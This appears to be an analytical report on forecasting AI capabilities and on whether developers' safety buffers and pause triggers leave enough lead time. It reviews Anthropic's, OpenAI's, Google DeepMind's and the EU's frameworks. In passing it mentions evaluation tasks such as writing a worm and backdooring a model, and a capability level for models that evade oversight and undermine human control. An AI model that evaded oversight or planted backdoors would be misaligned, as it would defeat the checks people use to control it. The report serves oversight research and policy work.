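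The doubling time in METR's time horizon trend is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. At a 3.6-month doubling time, an error of 2.3 times shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months. METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could bias the estimated doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check for this.

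The same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in horizons as models passed through this range may therefore reflect the choice of tasks rather than faster improvement in the models. Outside this range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, so this effect can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly in 2026.

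*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure as models improve. Its results on more open-ended work are much less impressive. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

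Epoch had a similar experience when it gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts imply.

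I would expect this gap to matter more for some dangers than for others.

Hacking resembles the tests on which models have improved fastest, because an attack either works or fails and the result is immediate. Choosing a good research direction is more like the office work in Naam's data, so a trigger for automated AI research based on METR's chart may fire early.

### How human forecasters have done

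Forecasters who expected ordinary progress have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on earlier questions). The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked when AI will beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, but it is too early to check either forecast.

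People who follow the trends closely have made smaller mistakes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she had raised her guess in case the faster trend was real. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the longest time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

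By November, according to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's first forecast was too low by less than one doubling, and her correction may have been too large. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

The best-known forecast of very fast progress initially overestimated the pace. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes month by month how AI could automate AI research and then far surpass people. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that it predicted models would score 85 percent on SWE-bench, a programming test, by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75 percent. Greenblatt had also seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by that month, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

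Opinions now differ on whether the scenario is still too fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks reality is several months ahead of it, based on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Naam's figures suggest the scenario is still too fast, since its horizons are more than 100 times as long as those for in-house work at OpenAI and Google. Both could be right, because they compare different parts of the scenario with reality.

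### Slopes and steps

This table converts the main misses into months to make them easier to compare. The first two rows extend the old trends, and the other two concern single models.

| Forecast | Result | How early |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling from Opus 4.5: a 40-hour horizon in August 2027 | About 40 hours by November 2026 | About 9 months |
| ECI line for non-reasoning models: a score of 162 in May 2029 | June 2026 | About 35 months |
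| ECI line for reasoning models: a score of 174 in April 2027 | November 2026 | 2.5 to 5 months |
| Epoch's trend for exploiting software flaws | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 7 months |

The largest misses came mainly from getting the slope wrong. By June 2026, the old ECI trend line was almost 19 points too low. The jump when reasoning models arrived explains about 5 of those points, and the faster growth afterwards explains nearly all the rest. A developer could have corrected most of this error by redrawing the line after each new model, although the redrawn line would still have lagged for much of 2024 and 2025.

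A sudden jump in capability leaves no time to pause beforehand. The arrival of reasoning models equalled about nine months of progress at the old rate, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in one area, and Fable 5.2 was up to five months ahead overall. In each case, evidence of the jump appeared only after the model had been built.

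## What raises abilities without a larger training run?

After pretraining, a model can gain ability from reinforcement learning, more computation while it answers, better prompts and tools, and working with copies of itself. These gains account for almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. A pause trigger tied to loss would miss all of them, because developers measure loss on the base model, and one tied to training compute would detect only a large run of reinforcement learning.

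### Better models at the same loss

OpenAI's loss was flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and thezvi attributes nearly all of the progress in that period to post-training and the switch to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was just larger. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan that show how large the gains were. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, so they may differ a little from Epoch's.

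| Model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which was released eleven months earlier. Non-reasoning models were gaining 6 points a year, so they would have needed more than three and a half years to improve that much. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The same happened at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, as Faisal also reports.

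A pause trigger tied to loss could have stopped the wrong model. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A developer with a trigger at a loss of 0.89 would have paused for GPT-4.5 and released o3.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model tries each problem many times and a program checks the results, for example by running the model's code. Training then adjusts the weights to make whatever led to a correct answer more likely. This works best in programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI found that progress had sped up. But Epoch notes that developers started using more reinforcement learning, more computation at answering time and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so its data can't show how much each contributed.

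A large enough reinforcement learning run would set off a trigger that counts all training compute, but a small run that works well might not. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, the reinforcement learning stage took relatively little compute for some models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4, and a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how much compute that stage used.

Many AI laws have the same weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that rules in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assume that more advanced abilities come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. (Caputo also saw growing evidence that pretraining was hitting a wall, which the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 contradicts.)

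A developer who forecasts gains by extending a curve of scores against training steps can underestimate them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on mathematics problems had apparently levelled off at 30 percent. The researchers restarted training from that plateau with a constant learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. After 2,000 steps, accuracy had reached 40.8 percent, a gain of more than a third that a forecast based on the plateau would have missed.

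A steep early rise in the score may also be a poor predictor of how good the model will eventually become. In the same study, about 86 percent of the total strengthening of the model's internal features happened in the first 50 steps, when the model was mostly learning to format its answers as required. Its reasoning improved more slowly.

The result also depends on what the model learned just before reinforcement learning. Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) divides the finished model's score into the base model's score and the gain from each stage:

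$$P_{\text{post}} = P_0 + \Delta P_{\text{sft}}(x_{\text{sft}}) + \Delta P_{\text{rl}}(x_{\text{rl}})$$

P₀ is the base model's score, and each x is the compute spent on the corresponding stage. If a model scores 20 percent before fine-tuning, 45 percent after it, and 60 percent after reinforcement learning, the two gains are 25 and 15 percentage points. A developer could fit a curve to each gain, but the reinforcement learning curve starts from the score reached by fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on new worked examples may make the old reinforcement learning curve useless.

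*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found this kind of dependence in a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the model's worked examples showed various strategies for solving mathematics problems, reinforcement learning could pick out the better ones. When the researchers made the reinforcement learning problems harder, the model got better at the strategies themselves. If the choice of problems matters this much, the amount of compute isn't enough to predict the outcome.

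Forecasts work better when the training recipe stays fixed. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied their hints method to post-trained Qwen and Gemma models, using the smaller models' results to predict how the largest would do on competition mathematics or very hard exam questions. A developer can use this to predict what a larger model would gain from the same recipe, but not what next year's recipe would add to a model it already has. The team expects hints to help forecast reinforcement learning too, but hasn't shown this yet.

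### More computation while answering

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and each extra word takes more computation. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI states that writing out the working doesn't reduce a model's loss. Loss measures how well the model predicts each token of a fixed text without any working first.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a base model's loss correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. A loss-based trigger might therefore detect that a model is getting better at answering immediately, but not that it is getting better at using an hour of written reasoning.

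Users can also spend more computation by running the model again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise a success, which is easy in hacking. Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network in 3 of its first 10 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

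No training happens between these attempts, so a trigger tied to training compute wouldn't notice anything.

Gains from repeated attempts are harder to predict than the formula suggests. Suppose a model solves 30 percent of the problems on a test on its first attempt. If it has a 30 percent chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would raise its score to 97 percent. But if it has an even chance on 60 percent of the problems and no chance on the rest, ten attempts would raise its score only to about 60 percent. Because the average score on the first attempt is the same in both cases, a developer has to measure the success rate on each problem. Where successes are very rare, it may need thousands of attempts to see one.

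### Prompts, tools and teams of agents

A developer or user can also give a model worked examples, a web browser, or a scaffold, which is a program that runs the model step by step and controls its next input. Some scaffolds have the model assign parts of a task to copies of itself. Scaffolds don't change the base model's loss.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much extra training compute such techniques were worth. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 50 percent on a test, and a calculator raises its score to 57 percent. If a model without the calculator would need compute C′ to score 57 percent, then the compute-equivalent gain is

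$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that the calculator helped as much as five times the training compute would have. The team ran no experiments of its own and calculated the gains from other researchers' results. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Some of the results were:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of answering |
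|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Using a second model to choose among 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions and learns from its mistakes | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
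| Training on human demonstrations and preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, but none on many language tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

The techniques in the table require so little one-time compute that none of them would reach a trigger set at, say, double the training compute of the last model.

The very large gains are less impressive than they look. If a test score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute, a technique that adds Δ points has a gain of

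$$\text{CEG} = 10^{\Delta/b}$$

An improvement of 7 points is equivalent to about 5 times the compute if b is 10, but about 3,200 times if b is 2. A huge gain may therefore just mean that more pretraining barely helps on that test. Davidson's team applied a straight-line formula of this kind to one set of mathematics results and got gains of 1,700 times for fine-tuning and 1.2 million times for fine-tuning combined with majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. The team called some of these estimates implausibly high.

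It also warned that researchers tend to publish the comparisons that make their techniques look good. The individual figures are unreliable, and they come from models as old as GPT-3. Still, so many techniques showed substantial gains that it seems sound to conclude that cheap improvements after pretraining could raise some abilities as much as ten or a hundred times the training compute would.

Combinations of techniques are harder to assess. If one technique has a gain of 5 and another a gain of 10, multiplying them suggests a gain of 50 from using both. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain is usually smaller because of diminishing returns, but they had too little data to check.

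For agents, the conversion to training compute may not make sense, because no amount of extra training compute would let a raw language model browse the web or run code as an agent can. The researchers thought it would be better to compare one agent with another, but few such comparisons existed. We also can't learn much from the agent in the table about the large teams of agents that developers now run.

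More recent work shows that an old model can become more capable when a better one comes out. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had various models build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and tested them on 3,900 questions. When GPT-5.4-mini built its own, its accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points. Scaffolds from stronger models raised it further, without changing GPT-5.4-mini's weights. The biggest improvements came with scaffolds that had the task's structure built in, but scaffolds often combined several techniques, so the researchers couldn't be sure which one was responsible.

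A developer that tested GPT-5.4-mini at release would have underestimated what people could do with it once stronger models were available to help. A trigger based on test results can account for this later gain only if the developer retests old models, which is one reason for policies to set retesting intervals.

### How much these gains add each year

Ivanov takes a newer approach and compares models with the same loss instead of converting each technique into compute. For his 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best reasoning models with downloadable weights improved by 13.3 points a year, so a developer that watched only the loss would have missed about half of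 the progress.

The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores, so a developer might use it to roughly forecast a finished model's score from its base model. But the formula uses the release date as a proxy for every improvement in post-training and in the use of computation at answering time up to that day. To forecast next year's models, the developer has to assume those improvements will continue at the same pace. The ECI also combines many tests, so the forecast wouldn't show how good a coding agent the developer could make from a given base model.

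Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. It might apply least under a loss limit, where it would matter most, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would probably put much more effort into other ways of improving their models.

### Does pretraining set a ceiling?

Pachocki argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as adding that surprising new abilities mainly emerge as models get better at compressing text, which is equivalent to predicting it. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it. If this is right, loss limits how large a surprise post-training can produce, but it doesn't show how much of the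 potential gain a developer has already used.

Some evidence supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that short reinforcement learning runs mainly draw out abilities the base model already has. OpenAI spent years post-training models with losses near 0.90 without getting groundbreaking results in mathematics. Its first came from a model with a loss of about 0.76. This is only one case, however, and OpenAI's post-training methods had also improved by then.

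However, the same study found that longer reinforcement learning added some real reasoning ability. It also identified a small set of internal features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Inserting those features directly into the base model recovered only a small part of the gain, so reinforcement learning had done more than switch on a few existing features. Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise found that their model improved its strategies as well as choosing between them. Both experiments used much less training than a leading developer would, so they can't show where a ceiling would be for the best models.

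Faisal reports that Kaplan thinks loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. The scores of GPT-4o and o3 don't rule out an upper bound, but any upper bound at a loss of 0.90 is at least 22 points above what GPT-4o could do when OpenAI released it. That leaves a lot of room for surprise, given that Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous best score by only 5 points when it set its record in November 2026.

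In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) aren't sure how much further post-training can go without better pretraining. But they find it plausible that current base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If so, even a complete halt to pretraining wouldn't keep developers below that dangerous level.

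## What buffers have developers set below dangerous levels?

In 2023, Anthropic aimed to have its warning tests trigger while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. It dropped that number about a year later because it didn't think the science of testing was mature enough to support a specific figure. Later policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give no figure and leave the buffer's size to each company's judgement. The European Union's code of practice requires a safety margin but doesn't set its size.

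### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's models were at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic promised not to train one until it had security that criminal groups and other non-state attackers were unlikely to get past.

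To detect when a model was approaching level 3, Anthropic committed to test its models every time their effective compute grew fourfold, even during a training run. It made the buffer larger than this interval so that training could safely continue during testing.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and a sixfold buffer puts the trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units doesn't set off the trigger, and if tests come at every fourfold increase, its next one is at 396. It can then grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it becomes dangerous. In this worst case, the wait between tests uses up about three-quarters of the buffer (counted in doublings), and the testers have to finish within the last quarter. If tests came at every sixfold increase instead, the next one would be at 594 units, just below the dangerous level.

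Anthropic explained why the buffer should be larger than the interval between tests, but not why that interval should be fourfold. It suggested that more dangerous levels might need a test at every doubling, or a larger buffer to allow for progress in post-training.

The policy called for measuring effective compute by tracking how a model's capabilities scaled, for example through its loss on a test set. Loss misses much of what post-training adds. GPT-4o and o3, for example, later had similar losses even though o3 was more capable. But the policy also required a test every three months, however little effective compute had grown, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

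Anthropic used a test score as the trigger. For autonomy, it listed five provisional tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. One was to write a worm that spreads across poorly protected computers, and another was to hide a backdoor in a small open model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing at least half of the tasks set off the trigger.

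Suppose a model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts at every task. It would pass each task about 65 percent of the time, and would pass at least three of the five, enough to set off the trigger, about 77 percent of the time. So the trigger would usually be reached while the model was still quite unreliable. But Anthropic gave no calculation showing that a model that passes half the tasks is still a factor of six in compute below the dangerous level. Such a calculation would have required a forecast of how scores on these tasks rise with compute, and forecasts for particular tasks are often poor.

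If the trigger fired and the security for the next level was ready, training could continue. Otherwise Anthropic had to pause and investigate, with several possible outcomes:

- If the test had fired too early, with more than a sixfold buffer to spare, Anthropic would write new tests and revise the policy before it resumed training.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security in place.
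- If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's abilities before training it, including the chance that it would reach the next level. These forecasts were meant only to inform executives and the board, so the pause didn't depend on them.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

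Version 2.0 of the policy took effect in October 2024. The main changes to the buffer and the tests were:

| | September 2023 | October 2024 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests after | a fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements |
| Buffer | sixfold | no number; the model must be "sufficiently far" below the threshold |
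| What sets off stronger safeguards | a score on warning tests | failure to show that the model is far enough away |
| Forecasts | before each training run, for information | at each full test, of how results will change before the next one |

Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that it had found specific methods could go out of date as research moved on. It still hoped to set a precise buffer one day, but thought the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right size.

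Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six for a more practical reason. Testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over work on better methods. The new rule counted six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and agent scaffolds. Anthropic used calendar time because it could not measure how much these improvements added. A six-month interval therefore allows for a larger gain when post-training improves quickly than when it stalls.

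The new policy was stricter in one respect. In 2023, Anthropic could proceed with a model that scored below the trigger. From October 2024, it had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold unless widely accessible post-training methods improved surprisingly fast. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as past the threshold, as it did in 2025 when it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Under this rule, a poor test leads to earlier safeguards because it makes safety harder to demonstrate.

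The argument also had to leave "headroom" in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the months after testing. Anthropic admitted this was very hard to estimate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision. An outsider could have checked whether a model passed three of five tasks, but would find it much harder to check whether the two executives had left enough headroom.

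If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before the stronger safeguards were ready, but the policy did not require this.

Version 2.0 also turned the old autonomy trigger into a checkpoint. Abilities that would have required stronger safeguards in 2023 now led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought they were dangerous enough to need those safeguards.

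Anthropic used a similar checkpoint for automated AI research: the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that can't do these is clearly some way from replacing researchers, so Anthropic didn't need to run the harder tests on it. Anthropic aimed to have level 3 security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model could do the checkpoint tasks. The size of this kind of buffer depends on how quickly models get from the easier task to the dangerous one.

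Versions 2.1 and 2.2, from March and May 2025, kept the same test intervals. In version 2.1, Anthropic split the threshold for AI research into two levels and added a threshold for helping states' weapons programmes. It also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before training a model at the level below.

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, if one model turned out to need stronger security that wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause pretraining of any other model that became equally capable. Anthropic defined "equally capable" as having at least the same effective compute. The rule had no buffer, because it applied only once the second model had caught up with the first.

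### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed Anthropic's earlier commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

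The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap, whose goals aren't hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer includes the fourfold test interval. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ a lot on what counts as a good argument, and would like third parties to judge these arguments.

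The remaining deadlines are for publishing analysis. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. In both cases the model already exists, so these deadlines can't provide lead time before training.

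Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met partly by expected progress. In discussing this threshold, the company writes that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" that would call for milder versions of the same safeguards. This remark is the nearest thing to a new buffer, but it was already in version 3.0, and version 3.4 still doesn't include any such thresholds.

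An appendix sets out when Anthropic still promises to delay. Both promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
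- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The first condition would be hard to meet now because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record ECI score of Claude Fable 5.2 about a week after Anthropic released that model in November 2026. The second requires good evidence about every leading competitor, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either condition holds. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't name a test result or a distance from the threshold that would oblige it to pause.

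### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing risk. In the first two areas, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI hasn't specified what those would be, so it must halt further development until it has.

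OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. The framework doesn't give the scores, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it doesn't discuss the details of the tests either. The definition also doesn't require the scores to be below the dangerous level, whereas those in Anthropic's 2023 tests were supposed to be. A model could therefore reach the score and the dangerous level at the same time.

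OpenAI's framework uses test scores, but the buffer is a judgement. An internal group of senior staff weighs the score against other evidence, such as how good the test was, and can order slower studies with human experts. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision.

OpenAI also tries to act early in other ways, such as starting work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. It also requires extra safeguards during development for any model that it forecasts will reach Critical. But the framework doesn't specify how likely reaching Critical must be or how far ahead OpenAI should look, so two people with the same forecast could disagree about whether the rule applies.

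The High threshold can serve as an early warning of Critical. In the self-improvement category, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. OpenAI explains that by then it needs to have made significant progress on the large safety and security investments that Critical will require. This is a sensible reason for an earlier threshold, but it doesn't show that OpenAI will have time to finish the work before a model reaches Critical.

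In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. It had reached that conclusion after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The framework's written rule covers models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, but what the rule requires when the company can't tell is less clear.

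### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses an alert threshold as the buffer for each critical capability level. The alert should be triggered if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind explains the size of its buffer most clearly. The buffer has to cover the progress models make between assessments. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some test, the best models gain 4 points a month, and full assessments are five months apart. The alert threshold then has to be 80 or lower. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the company has to lower the threshold to 60 or run full assessments every two and a half months. Google DeepMind says it may use these options if faster progress makes the buffer too small.

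But the framework doesn't give any such numbers or set a fixed interval between assessments. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier case for the model's safety. The buffer is therefore hard to calculate, because its size depends on the time between assessments, which nobody knows in advance.

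When an alert fires, the company investigates how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. If it decides that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may update the alert threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar option. Companies probably need such an option to deal with false alarms, but it also lets them move the threshold just when it becomes inconvenient. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, considers the latest version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

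That version, from April 2026, added tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical ones and call for lighter precautions. For weapons, a model reaches the tracked level when it poses a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. A model reaches another tracked level when it understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then regularly reassesses the risk, including the risk from using the model internally. These levels are much like the earlier thresholds that Anthropic thought might be sensible.

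Google DeepMind's framework has never made a pause automatic after an alert. Under the first version, from 2024, if a model reached the warning level before its safeguards were ready, the company would either pause development or release, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. Under the 2026 version, the company can keep developing a model that has passed a critical level for misuse, even without the safeguards required for release, if the model's weights are secure enough. It can judge the security adequate if it matches what others use for similar models, even if it falls short of the level the framework recommends.

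### The European Union's code of practice

Developers who sign the EU code commit to dividing each serious risk into tiers and leaving a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that stop working. The code leaves each developer to work out how large the margin should be.

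It also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability for each date, and they must explain their assumptions. People building safeguards could use the estimate to judge how long they have, but only if the developer keeps it up to date. By June 2026, dates based on the ECI trend for non-reasoning models were almost three years too late.

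## Are buffers of that size wide enough?

A sixfold buffer is probably too narrow. It can cover ordinary progress between tests, but not that progress followed by a jump like the one Claude Mythos Preview made in hacking. A buffer about three times as wide would cover both, plus some error in the tests, if effective compute is a good guide to danger. Even that might not be enough, because nobody knows how large a jump could be.

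### What a buffer has to cover

A buffer has to be wider than four things put together:

$$b > T + R + m + j$$

Each term is in months of normal progress:

- b is the width of the buffer.
- T is the longest time between tests.
- R is the response time, from the start of a test until the developer has acted on the result.
- m is the measurement error, meaning how far the test might understate what the model can do.
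- j is the largest plausible jump, meaning how far a single new model might land ahead of the trend.

If the buffer is a factor B of effective compute, and effective compute grows by a factor G each year, then

$$b = 12 \times \frac{\ln B}{\ln G}$$

This condition is a reconstruction, not a rule from any company's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* allowed for the first two terms but gave no figure for the other two.

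The response time depends on the developer's goal. To halt before the dangerous level, the developer only has to confirm the result and stop training, which took six weeks in the example at the start. To avoid halting at all, it also has to finish the missing safeguards, which took a further five months in that example.

### How long a sixfold buffer lasts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.4* (2026) uses ninefold growth in effective compute a year as an illustration, with compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripling. At double that pace, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, as much as it would otherwise grow in two. The table adds rates of sixfold and 18-fold a year, which keep the tripling of compute but use the low and high estimates of algorithmic progress (twofold and sixfold a year).

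| Yearly growth in effective compute | A sixfold buffer lasts | A fourfold gain takes | Time left after a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 12 months | 9.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 7.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 18-fold | 7.4 months | 5.8 months | 1.7 months |
| 81-fold | 4.9 months | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |

The last column shows the lead time in a bad case, where a model scores just below the trigger and the next test comes only after a fourfold gain. A developer that needs six weeks to confirm a result would have enough time at the first three rates but not at the last.

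The pace of progress has nearly doubled before. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, about seven months after Anthropic published its sixfold buffer. If growth in effective compute had sped up by the same proportion from the ninefold annual rate, the same buffer would have lasted about 5.2 months instead of 9.8.

Progress in a particular dangerous capability can also speed up by a different amount than AI progress in general. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities now double every four months instead of every eight. A buffer of three doublings would therefore have shrunk from two years to one.

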